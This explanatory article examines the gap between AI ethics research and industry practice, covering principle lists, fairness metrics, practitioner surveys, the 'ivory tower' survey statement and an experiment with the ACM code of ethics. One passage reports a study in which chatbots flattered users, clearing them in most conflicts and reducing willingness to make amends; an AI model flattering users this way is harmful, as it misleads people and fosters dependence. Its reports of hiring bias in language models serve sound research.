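# The gap between AI ethics research and industry practice: the "ivory tower" critique and how practitioners judge ethics claims

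## What AI ethics research offers and who is meant to use it

AI ethics is the study of the harms, values and duties involved in building and using artificial intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists contribute to it, and much of what they publish is meant for practitioners outside universities, the people who build, manage or deploy AI systems in organisations. Many practitioners say the work does not help them decide anything, and some say the researchers live in an ivory tower, isolated from engineering. How fair this criticism is depends partly on which work they mean, because "AI ethics" covers declarations of principle, psychological experiments, software and philosophy.

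### What the researchers produce

The best-known products of AI ethics research are lists of principles. In 2018 a group of scholars called AI4People proposed five: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability (people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it). The first four come from medical ethics. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted a standard for AI through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) shows in a side-by-side comparison that the standard's values largely overlap with the five principles. A developer can learn from such a list what a good system would be like, but not how to build one.

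Other research measures harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. The researchers took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum's readers had voted to be in the wrong. Answers from 11 AI models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who used the flattering chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends, and they rated its answers as better.

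A third line of work turns an ethical idea into something an engineer can compute. Fairness metrics are the standard example, and two of them show why the choice matters. "Disparate impact" compares how often a system selects people from different groups. "Equal opportunity" looks only at qualified people and requires that they have the same chance in each group:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

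Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a job, and 50 in group A are qualified but only 20 in group B. A screening tool picks 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. Yet it selects 40 people from A and 16 from B, a ratio of 0.4. Under the usual rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Free software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360 will calculate such measures, but the user must decide which one ought to hold, which is a moral and legal question. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found that people who want to use such toolkits often do not understand how these two metrics differ.

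Documentation formats are a more modest contribution. A model card is a short document in which developers record what a model is for, how it performed in tests on different groups of people, and where it fails. A datasheet records who collected a dataset, from whom, and for what purpose. A hospital considering buying software to classify skin lesions could check the model card to see whether the developer tested the software on dark skin.

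AI ethics research also offers critical and philosophical argument, which may come with no tool. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking. They argue that decisions that look purely technical often involve ethical choices. A developer in this field has to decide which features of an online escort advertisement count as signs of trafficking, and the same features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A project plan would probably list that decision as data preparation, but it also affects who comes under suspicion. If an argument like this succeeds, it changes which problems readers notice, and any benefit from that is hard to measure.

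### Who the practitioners are

Engineers and data scientists write the code, choose the data and run the tests, so they need something close to a specification. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out that engineers can know that fairness matters without yet knowing how to design a fair system, or accept that humans should oversee it without knowing who should do so or at what stage. Their answer is a three-hour training session with a checklist of issues and a catalogue of possible measures, each marked as technical, organisational or both. They teach designers separately from reviewers because deciding what to build requires different practice from assessing a project that others propose.

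Product managers set a team's priorities, divide its resources and prepare the product for release. They have less use for a formula than for a standard that defines what is responsible enough to ship and what it would take to get there. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them product managers by title. About 77% of the survey respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a problem for them or their team, while only 46% named a lack of resources or tools. One interviewee said that colleagues did not know what to test or why, and that promotions depended on shipping.

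An ethics professional is a practitioner whose job is to bring ethical considerations into a company's products. Companies usually call this work "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. Ethics professionals tend to know the research already, but they need evidence and arguments that will persuade colleagues who do not. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ali and colleagues, in which ethics professionals spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources and presenting ethical measures as improvements in product quality. According to Deng and colleagues, staff with a background in ethics, law or design often struggle to turn a policy into instructions that a technical team can follow.

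So one paper can be more useful to some of these readers than to others. An engineer could take the test questions and scoring method from the study of flattering chatbots. A product manager would want to know whether users will leave if the flattery stops, and there is some reason for worry because people preferred the flattering version. An ethics professional would look for a result strong enough to present to both. When a practitioner calls the research useless, that judgment may depend on the job they were trying to do.

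### From "what" to "how"

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from around the world and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and academic and research institutions nine. People who blame academics for so many vague principles can overlook that most of the guidelines came from elsewhere.

These 84 documents shared much of their vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. There was much less agreement on what the terms meant. Depending on the document, an organisation could achieve transparency by publishing source code, explaining how it uses data, admitting a system's limitations or disclosing its investments in AI. Only three documents were addressed to developers or designers in general, though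 another 24 were addressed to the issuing body's own members or staff, who at a technology company would include engineers.

Hagendorff (2019) critically examined AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. Morley and colleagues cite him for the observation that almost all of the guidelines suggest technical solutions exist, but very few explain any. They called for a second phase of AI ethics that would move from the "what" to the "how". To help with this, they built a typology in the form of a large table. Its rows are the five AI4People principles, and its columns are seven stages in the life of a machine-learning system: business case, design, data collection, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. They reviewed 425 sources and placed the tools and methods they found in the table's cells. Hladikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, put the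 total number of these tools and methods at 106.

A developer who wanted to avoid harm could read along the non-maleficence row. It starts with privacy principles for the planning stage, then lists code that strips unnecessary personal data from the inputs and a way of training models to resist deliberate attacks, and ends with a procedure for auditing privacy once the system is running.

Tools clustered where explicability meets testing, while other parts of the table were much thinner and the deployment column was nearly empty. Most of the tools in that cluster were statistical techniques for explaining a model's output after the fact. Morley and colleagues suspected that explanation had attracted so much work because it looks mathematically tractable. Although they wanted the tools to succeed, they judged early on that the vast majority were not actionable, because the makers gave little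 help on how to use them. Even where code was available, the instructions were often sparse and the skill required was high.

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, asked practitioners which ethics resources they had used and which they would find useful. Of 54 survey respondents, 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The figures for codes of conduct were about 20% and 24%. The sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern does fit the researchers' six interviews, in which interviewees said that there were too many frameworks to choose from and that the principles meant different things to different people. One said of doing the right thing, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

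Most recently, the field has turned towards tools for a single industry. Hladikova and colleagues call this the third moment of AI ethics, after principles and general tools. They argue that AI now serves fields as different as transport, medicine and justice, where the risks and conflicts of interest differ, so guidance for everyone will seem foreign to each group. They reworked the typology into an open-source guide on a platform that software teams already use for technical documentation, and added a part for self-driving vehicles. All nine practitioners in that industry who responded found it relatable, but in their comments they asked for more detail, more precise instructions and more examples.

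### Two gaps and three questions

Writers on this subject often describe a principles-to-practice gap, the difference between published ethical principles and what people do when they build systems. A separate gap, between researchers and practitioners, concerns whether practitioners know the research and whether they trust the people who write it.

Each problem can exist without the other. A company may publish its own transparency principle and then release a model with no documentation, without involving any academics. An engineer may test carefully for bias because the law requires it, without having read any ethics papers or thinking much of the people who write them. The two problems also need different remedies. Clearer papers will not change a bonus scheme that rewards speed, and the authority to delay a launch is of limited help to someone who does not know what to look for.

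Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to the idea of a principles-to-practice gap. They argue that people work out what a principle requires as they meet particular data, users and problems, rather than implementing a finished principle, and that their profession and institution shape which concerns they notice. This seems right as a warning against scoring a team's work against a fixed list. But some gaps are plain on any view, such as when a company promises to audit its models and never does.

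The ivory tower critique is mainly about researchers and practitioners, and it combines three questions: how far the research helps practitioners make better decisions (usefulness), how far it addresses the conditions they work under (relevance), and how far they believe the research or its authors (credibility). Hladikova and colleagues presented the three to their respondents as separate statements. They are worth separating because a practitioner can fully believe a finding and still have no use for it.

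*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models for racial bias in hiring. The models decided whether to call fictitious job applicants for a first interview. The applicants came in pairs that were identical except for their names, one typical of White Americans and one of Black Americans. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, enough to detect small differences. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the study from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

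An engineer building a screening tool on a current model could accept the GPT-3.5 result without reservation and still not know what to do. Correcting for a bias towards White applicants might well enlarge a bias that already runs the other way. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests on six models that anyone can download, in which scores depended on the wording of the job advertisement. "Agentic" wording, the language of drive and assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates. That study labelled candidates explicitly by demographic group, whereas Gao and colleagues relied on names, so the two sets of results need not conflict. But even an engineer who believes both can't tell from them how one particular model will behave with one company's advertisements. The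 paired test is probably more useful here than any of the published gaps, because the engineer can rerun it on the system in question.

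## What the "ivory tower" survey question measures

Hladikova, Wang and Martinho asked practitioners how far they agreed with three statements, one each for usefulness, relevance and credibility. The relevance statement was "AI Ethics researchers live in an ivory tower isolated from practice", which is almost the usual wording of the critique. The survey was very small, and its statements came from a much larger study of American schools, where people answered them quite differently.

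### Nine answers from the self-driving industry

Hladikova and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether their guide to AI ethics tools made sense to people who develop self-driving vehicles. In January 2024 they emailed a questionnaire to 40 companies in the industry. Nine people responded, two of them with some answers missing. Five worked in software development, three in research and development and one in product management. Two were in their first three years on the job, and one had more than 15 years' experience. On average they rated their own knowledge of AI ethics at 60 out of 100.

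Six of the nine respondents somewhat agreed that "AI Ethics addresses questions that help my team make better decisions". Four somewhat agreed that the researchers live in an ivory tower, and four somewhat agreed that "The AI Ethics claims are trustworthy". For each statement, everyone else chose "neither agree nor disagree".

Of the nine respondents, six said that AI ethics helps their team and four said that its researchers are isolated, so at least one must have said both. This is slight but direct evidence that a person can hold both opinions. The published totals do not show whether the four who accepted the ivory tower statement also trusted the claims.

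The questionnaire also asked how often ethics came up at each stage of a project. For development, the first stage in the guide, only one person said "most of the time" and nobody said "always". Six people gave one of those two answers for monitoring, which happens once a system is in use, and five did for deployment. Yet the inventory of tools that Hladikova and colleagues compiled for the guide has only two entries for monitoring: software for defending a model against attacks and an article on data protection law. If these nine people are typical, ethics comes up most at a stage where researchers have offered relatively little help, which would be a problem of relevance regardless of what people think of the "ivory tower" critique.

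The trial of the guide had mixed results. All nine respondents found it relatable, and seven thought it flowed well. Three said they would adopt it, three said they would not, and the published counts leave out the other three. Only two people had missing data, so at least one of those three presumably gave some answer other than yes or no. The written comments suggest why people held back. Hladikova and colleagues list requests to separate the critical steps from the merely desirable ones, to allow for teams with little time, and to recommend coding practices. Practitioners can evidently recognise their own work in a tool and still not want to use it. The respondents were also giving their ratings to the people who had made the guide, so their unanimous view that it was relatable may partly reflect politeness.

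### How much nine answers can show

Four out of nine is 44%, and it would be easy to write that 44% of practitioners think AI ethics researchers live in an ivory tower. A confidence interval shows how little the figure supports that. Suppose the nine were a random sample of all practitioners in the industry. The exact 95% interval contains every value of the true share that would not make a result of four out of nine too surprising, where "too surprising" means a chance below 2.5% in either direction. Its two ends are the solutions of these equations:

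P(4 or more of 9 agree, if the true share is p_low) = 0.025

P(4 or fewer of 9 agree, if the true share is p_high) = 0.025

The solutions are about 14% and 79%, so the answers are compatible with any share of practitioners in that range accepting the statement. Six respondents said that AI ethics helps their team, which gives an interval of about 30% to 93%, too wide to establish whether a majority of practitioners agrees.

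Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they account only for random sampling error and the nine respondents were volunteers. At least 31 of the 40 companies sent no reply. People who answer an unsolicited email about AI ethics probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. That could make them friendlier to the researchers, or more critical if they have read enough to be annoyed. Because the direction of this bias is unknown, no formula can correct for it.

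Hladikova and colleagues acknowledge the small sample as a clear limitation. They used the responses mainly to improve their guide, and nine sets of comments are quite helpful for that, but the sample is too small for the percentages to be a good estimate of what the industry thinks.

### Where the statements came from

The three statements are adapted from a survey of 733 school principals and school district officials across the United States about education research, reported in *How School and District Leaders Access, Perceive, and Use Research* (Penuel, Briggs and colleagues, 2017). The researchers drew their sample from a commercial directory of more than 41,000 such people in the 1,000 largest districts, choosing at random within 14 groups defined by job and district size. Of the 1,422 people they approached, 51.5% completed the survey. *Findings from a National Study on Research Use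 Among School and District Leaders* (Penuel, Briggs and colleagues, 2016) reports that they first sent each person a letter with a $10 gift card, then followed up as many as six times, including three phone calls.

Researchers and education leaders met for two days in 2014 to decide what the survey should measure and to draft statements in language that school leaders would use themselves, drawing partly on existing collections. The team then interviewed 40 leaders about how they understood the draft questions, revised the wording, and tried the new version on another 265. Every page of the final questionnaire defined research as systematic, evidence-based work on a particular question.

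Twenty of the statements measured attitudes on three scales. The value scale had eight statements about whether research can inform decisions, the relevance scale had four about whether research bears on the problems schools face, and the credibility scale had eight about whether research findings deserve confidence. Respondents saw the statements mixed together and could strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. Because some statements criticised research, the team reversed their scoring before averaging each person's answers. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, supported the three scales, with a few exceptions.

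Penuel and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to measure how closely people's answers to the statements in each scale were related. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and it rises when people who score high on one statement also score high on the others. It was .82 for value, .74 for credibility and .67 for relevance. The relevance figure is on the low side, partly because that scale had only four statements and alpha tends to rise with the number of statements.

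Hladikova and colleagues took one statement from each scale:

| What it concerns | Statement for school leaders | Agreed or strongly agreed | Self-driving practitioners who somewhat agreed with the adapted version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness ("value") | Research addresses questions that help make better decisions | 97% | 6 of 9 |
| Relevance | Education researchers work in an ivory tower and are isolated from practice | 13% | 4 of 9 |
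| Credibility | The claims that research studies make are trustworthy | 84% | 4 of 9 |

### Why the two sets of answers do not compare

The two surveys differed in much more than sample size, so it is hard to conclude from the table that AI practitioners think far worse of AI ethics than school leaders do of education research. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true share who accept the ivory tower statement were 13% in both groups, a random sample of nine would include four or more such people only about 2% of the time.

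School leaders had no neutral option, so those with no firm view had to choose a side. The self-driving engineers could choose the middle, and between three and five of the nine did so on each statement. If they had been forced to choose, between six and nine would have said that AI ethics helps their team, and between four and nine would have said that they trust its claims. Both ranges include the school leaders' percentages, so the answer scale alone could account for those two differences. It cannot account for the third, because removing the middle option could only add to the four engineers who accepted the ivory tower statement. The answer labels may have had the opposite effect here. "Somewhat agree" expresses less commitment than "agree", so a lukewarm critic might choose "somewhat agree" but avoid "agree".

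Hladikova and colleagues describe their respondents as "somewhat neutral" about AI ethics and its researchers, but some of those who chose the middle answer may have had no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports a 2008 experiment in Britain in which interviewers asked about 3,100 people for their opinion on one of three subjects: the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who answered "neither/nor" then had to explain why. Depending on the subject, only 13% to 25% of them said that they held a view in the middle, and most of the rest had no opinion. Offering "don't know" as an explicit choice in a second round did not reduce the number of "neither/nor" answers. People who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely than others to answer "neither/nor" when they meant "don't know", probably because they felt they ought to have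 a view.

The researchers had deliberately picked obscure subjects, and people may find it easier to admit ignorance in an online form than to an interviewer. Still, an engineer who volunteers for a survey on AI ethics and has never read a paper by an AI ethicist is in a somewhat similar position. *Neither agree nor disagree*, a 2024 article on the use and misuse of this answer, gives other reasons for choosing it, including unclear questions, indifference and disagreement with how a question is framed. Any of these could explain the five neutral answers about the ivory tower.

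A further problem comes from using a single statement in place of a scale. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, estimates how reliable one typical statement would be on its own. For a scale of k statements with reliability α, it is:

reliability of one statement = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

For relevance, this gives 0.67 / (4 − 3 × 0.67), or about .34. The figure is about .36 for value and .26 for credibility. Only about a quarter to a third of the variation in answers to one statement therefore reflects the attitude that the whole scale measures, and the rest comes from the statement's wording or from chance. These figures are approximate because the formula treats the statements in a scale as interchangeable.

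The school leaders' answers varied widely from statement to statement. All four relevance statements were critical of research, but 13% agreed with the one about the ivory tower, 24% agreed that there was a disconnect between the research world and the educational world, and 52% agreed that findings were no longer useful to them by the time of publication. A team that had borrowed the statement about slow publication instead of the ivory tower one would have had a baseline four times as high. Answers on the credibility scale varied just as much. While 84% found the claims of research studies trustworthy, about a third thought that researchers frame their results to make a political point.

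One-statement measures also can't correct for people who tend to agree with whatever they read. The school survey included both praise and criticism, so reversed scoring would have cancelled out some of this effect. Hladikova and colleagues used two favourable statements and one critical one, reported each separately, and found that none of the nine respondents disagreed with any of them. A habit of agreeing would produce roughly this result, but so could politeness combined with moderate opinions.

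The adapted wording differs from the original, most seriously in the credibility statement. "The claims that research studies make" became "The AI Ethics claims", which leaves unclear whose claims are meant. An engineer at a self-driving company might think of a measurement of how often a detector misses children, a philosopher's argument that a car must never weigh one life against another, or a competitor's promise that its vehicles are fair to everyone. The engineer could trust the measurement but reject the argument and distrust the promise. The school survey avoided much of this problem by defining research on every page. AI ethics needs a definition even more because, as Ratti (2025) argues in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the field grew too fast to settle its boundaries, its methods or what counts as expertise. The usefulness statement has a milder form of the same problem. Its subject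 is "AI Ethics" as a whole, so a practitioner could agree that it helps their team because of a company policy or training course that owed nothing to academic research.

In *The Ivory Tower* (2012), Shapin traces the phrase "ivory tower" from the Song of Songs through praise of the Virgin Mary to a French poem of 1837, in which a critic teased a fellow poet for his aloofness. For about a century afterwards, writers argued over whether such a retreat was good or bad for art. People began to apply the phrase regularly to universities and science around the Second World War, and by the late 1970s it had become almost purely an insult. The survey statement therefore combines two judgments, one about how much contact researchers have with practice and one about whether they deserve contempt for their distance from it.

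Someone who respects AI ethicists but thinks they seldom talk to engineers has no good answer to give. Polite respondents may reject the statement because of its tone, in which case their answers understate how isolated they think researchers are. The gap between 13% and 24% in the school survey fits this explanation, because "disconnect" is the gentler word. But "disconnect" also blames neither side, so tone is probably not the whole explanation.

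The school figures are also an imperfect basis for comparison. American school leaders had been under federal pressure for nearly two decades to base their decisions on evidence, and Penuel and colleagues suspect that this made some of them overstate how much they use research. The pressure may also have affected their opinions of research. People can also trust research without checking it. On a short test in the same survey, only 46% of those asked could identify the main advantage of assigning people to groups at random.

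The high share of self-driving practitioners who accepted the ivory tower statement might reflect a real difference between the two fields. It could just as well come from who volunteered, the softer answer label or a habit of agreeing, and nine questionnaires are not enough to separate these explanations.

### What a sound survey would need

The hardest part would be finding the right people to ask. American school districts publish their staff lists and a company sells the combined directory, but no comparable list of AI practitioners exists. The usual substitutes reach people who do the work but cannot show what share of all practitioners holds a given view. For example, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 study of how companies involve outsiders in AI development, recruited through LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey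 participants. Prolific could not pick out AI practitioners directly, so the researchers filtered for related activities such as coding and then screened people with questions about their experience. It might be better to get a varied set of companies to let researchers sample from their staff lists. The companies that agreed would not be typical, but the researchers would know who had been asked and who had not replied.

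Penuel and colleagues compared the people who answered their survey with those who did not. Respondents came from slightly smaller districts, with a somewhat higher average share of White students (46.0%, against 41.5%). A survey of AI practitioners could make the same comparison by job title, seniority and company size.

The necessary numbers are not enormous. To estimate a share to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence and in the worst case of an even split, a random sample needs about 385 people:

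n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

If half of those invited responded, as in the school survey, about 770 people would need to be invited. A margin of error of ten points needs only about 100 respondents. But engineers, product managers and ethics professionals want different things from research, so the survey should have about 100 of each. Penuel and colleagues set the same target for each of their seven job categories and met it in four.

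Penuel and Briggs (2019) put their questionnaires, data and analysis code in a public archive, so a new team could adapt all 20 attitude statements instead of three. The team would have to interview practitioners about the adapted wording and test again whether the answers fall into three groups, because answers that correlate among school principals may not correlate among software engineers. It would also need to define "AI ethics" on every page and ask separately about trust in empirical findings, moral arguments and companies' statements about their own products.

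A neutral option is worth keeping because some people hold a middle position. *Middle alternatives revisited* recommends following it with a question that separates them from people with no opinion. If the team also wanted to compare its results with the school survey, it could give a random half of its respondents the original four-point scale. The difference between the halves would show how much the scale affects the answers.

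Plainer questions would work better than one about an "ivory tower." A survey could ask whether AI ethics researchers understand the deadlines and data that a team works with, and how often the respondent has spoken to one in the past year. The second question would collect a fact about contact without repeating the insult. Researchers could answer a matching question about practitioners, and surveys can reach them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics about how often they do research with human participants and what stands in their way, and also interviewed 17 researchers.

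The school survey also asked leaders to name the piece of research that had been most valuable in a decision, or one that had changed their thinking, and to say why it was useful. Of the 733 respondents, 429 answered at least part of the question, and 379 gave enough detail for the team to identify the work. That is just over half the sample, whereas 97% agreed that research helps people make better decisions. Many people skip open questions because they are tired, so the missing answers do not prove that research had no influence on those respondents. The question is worth asking AI practitioners too, because researchers can look up a named paper and learn more from it than from another "somewhat agree".

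## Whether ethics research changes what practitioners decide

Six of the nine self-driving practitioners said that AI ethics helps their team make better decisions, but they were not asked which ones. Other researchers have looked for firmer evidence with an experiment, larger surveys, and counts of papers and patents. Their findings depended partly on what they counted as using research.

### Three ways of using research

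Scholars who study how organisations use research commonly distinguish three kinds of use. One is instrumental use, in which research settles a decision. For example, a team might run a fairness toolkit on its loan model, find that the model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, and postpone the launch. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which practitioners frequently use such toolkits to audit products, but an audit is instrumental use only if somebody acts on the result.

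Conceptual use changes how people see a problem without telling them what to do about it. In a 2023 study by Yildirim and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues describe, practitioners said that the People + AI Guidebook, a set of design guidelines from Google, had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. Because the guidebook came from a company, any academic influence was indirect. This may be typical, since practitioners in the US and UK often first meet these ideas through company policy or public debate and may never learn which ones began in a research paper.

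Symbolic use means using research to justify a decision that someone has already made. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Symbolic use can be honest. An ethics professional who is already convinced that a feature is harmful might search for a paper to persuade a manager, and the paper might be right. If it changes the manager's mind, the manager's use of it is instrumental.

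An experiment is well suited to detecting instrumental use because researchers can compare the decisions of people who saw the research with those of people who didn't. It would probably miss conceptual use, which may take years to develop.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for ethical decisions. In 2018 it updated the code for the first time since 1992. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes such decisions. They studied 63 software engineering students, who received extra credit on a course project, and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience, recruited through a survey company.

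Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, 29 students and 49 professionals, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The other group, 34 students and 56 professionals, learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

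Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of corporate codes. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided people in a pilot, because people don't need a code when the answer is obvious. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the software in some diesel cars kept pollution within the legal limit only when it detected an inspection.

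Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) said they would write the software to evade the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. The size of difference that a study can reliably detect depends on how many people are in each group. For the professionals, a single comparison at the usual 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about this size:

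(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.27

The experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the code of ethics changed the answers of about 27 in every 100 professionals. Correcting for the testing of 11 scenarios raised that threshold further. The correction was justified, because 11 independent tests of a code that had no effect would produce at least one "significant" result about 43% of the time. The largest gap among professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those who had seen the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of those who had not. Only a larger experiment could show whether that gap was a real effect or chance.

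Other features of the design also limit the result. Because the comparison group had read that the company had strong ethical standards, the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. It also measured what people said they would do, without pressure from a manager or deadline. A code might matter more when a developer needs something to cite when refusing an instruction, and a questionnaire about imagined choices would miss that. McNamara and colleagues list several experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect, including the study of business students on which they modelled their own.

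The experiment is even weaker evidence about AI ethics research in general, because it tested a professional code for all of computing rather than a piece of research. The code is most like the lists of principles that AI ethics has produced, so the result does support the complaint that such lists, on their own, do little to guide a developer. But it doesn't show whether an engineer would act on a measurement, such as evidence that a particular hiring model favours some names over others. To test that, researchers could give a relevant finding to a random half of the teams working on similar products and compare what the teams then build.

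Outside their main comparison, McNamara and colleagues also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the scenarios had agreed to write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had agreed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .013). The researchers suggest that showing developers how their own decisions resemble cases from the news might help. If knowing the story changed students' answers, that would be conceptual use, because they would now see the same programming task as fraud. But the researchers did not assign students to know the story, and students who care more about ethics may pay more attention to such news. In a statement from the researchers' university (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called an up-to-date code "admirable" and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

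### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach practitioners in many companies, but they rely on people's accounts of their own work. In an early example, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), Vakkuri and colleagues surveyed 211 software companies. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act. In later work, Vakkuri and colleagues found that many companies struggled to fit ethics into their existing ways of working and gave it lower priority when it competed with efficiency or business goals.

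Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited through Prolific and online forums. Respondents included managers, analysts, developers, testers, security specialists and some researchers and ethicists. Of the 411 who gave a location, 201 were in North America, 118 in Europe and only 16 in Asia.

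Product managers and requirements analysts, who work out what a system needs to do, generally reported being more familiar with AI ethics principles than other groups. Testers and security specialists were less familiar with most of them, apart from privacy and data protection. But the testers described looking for faults that affect vulnerable users and checking how a system performs for different populations, as many ethics papers recommend. Developers said they examined a model's outputs for bias and added more representative training data. Some practitioners evidently do this work without knowing much of the vocabulary, so a survey that measures familiarity with principles could underestimate how much ethical work they do. It could also overestimate the influence of research, since a tester may check different groups of users simply because that is good testing.

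Respondents in the EU, the wider European Economic Area and the UK reported less familiarity than North Americans with most principles, except for data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act. Deng and colleagues, however, report that studies of European practitioners consistently show higher awareness. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because many practitioners in those studies traced their awareness to EU regulation, particularly on privacy and security. In both sets of findings, Europeans know most about what the law covers. Legislation probably reaches practitioners more reliably than ethics papers do, though some research may have reached them through legislation.

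*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 51 practitioners. About 30% said they never worked on AI projects with experts from fields such as ethics, sociology or law, and two people (nearly 4%) said they always did. Yet two thirds rated collaboration between disciplines as important or extremely critical for responsible AI, and nobody rated it as not critical.

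The 30% figure is rough. Murali Rani and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts, online forums and LinkedIn. About half worked in general software development, so some who answered "never" may have had few AI projects where they could meet an ethicist. Even in a random sample of 51, the 95% interval would run from just under 20% to a little over 40%. The question also measures contact rather than use of research, since a developer can apply a published method without meeting anyone, and a meeting with a lawyer may involve no research.

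Murali Rani and colleagues also interviewed seven practitioners, one of whom, a machine learning engineer, said that his talk of ethics "purely comes from my personal views". Most survey respondents likewise said that their own values strongly influenced how they developed software. If they are right, it is unsurprising that reading the ACM code for a few minutes made no detectable difference. But people may not be good judges of where their values came from, and it is flattering to think of one's decisions as principled. So a survey about values will probably miss some of the influence of research.

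### Papers and patents

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, counted publications and patent citations rather than relying on self-reports. They started with 1,771 companies that held at least one US patent in AI and collected the companies' peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022. A machine-learning classifier sorted the papers into responsible AI, conventional AI and everything else. The researchers checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found that 92.4% were correct.

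Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published on responsible AI. More than 250 companies presented work at each of the ten leading conventional AI conferences. Only 33, 28 and six companies did so at the three leading responsible AI conferences, though these conferences are far smaller. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at the conventional conferences, while at the responsible AI conferences it stayed between about 20% and 23%.

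A few companies are much closer to the field. IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates comparable to elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences had at least one industry author. Later data show that companies have even more influence on generative AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,527 corporate papers and 3,578 academic ones between 2020 and March 2025. The corporate papers had 119,845 citations and the academic ones 78,858, and the corporate lead was larger still in research on safety and reliability. Companies therefore do some of the ethics and safety research themselves, and at the most active ones, some of the researchers are colleagues of the engineers.

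Writing papers is not the same as using them, so Ahmed and colleagues also looked at patents. A patent lists earlier work that bears on the invention, and this often includes scientific papers. The researchers matched these lists to the papers that they had classified:

| Patents | Source of the cited papers | Responsible AI papers cited | Conventional AI papers cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US patents | Universities | 396 | 15,236 |
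| All US patents | Companies | 88 | 7,532 |
| AI patents, 1985–2018 | Universities | 17 | 1,949 |
| AI patents, 1985–2018 | Companies | 3 | 1,438 |

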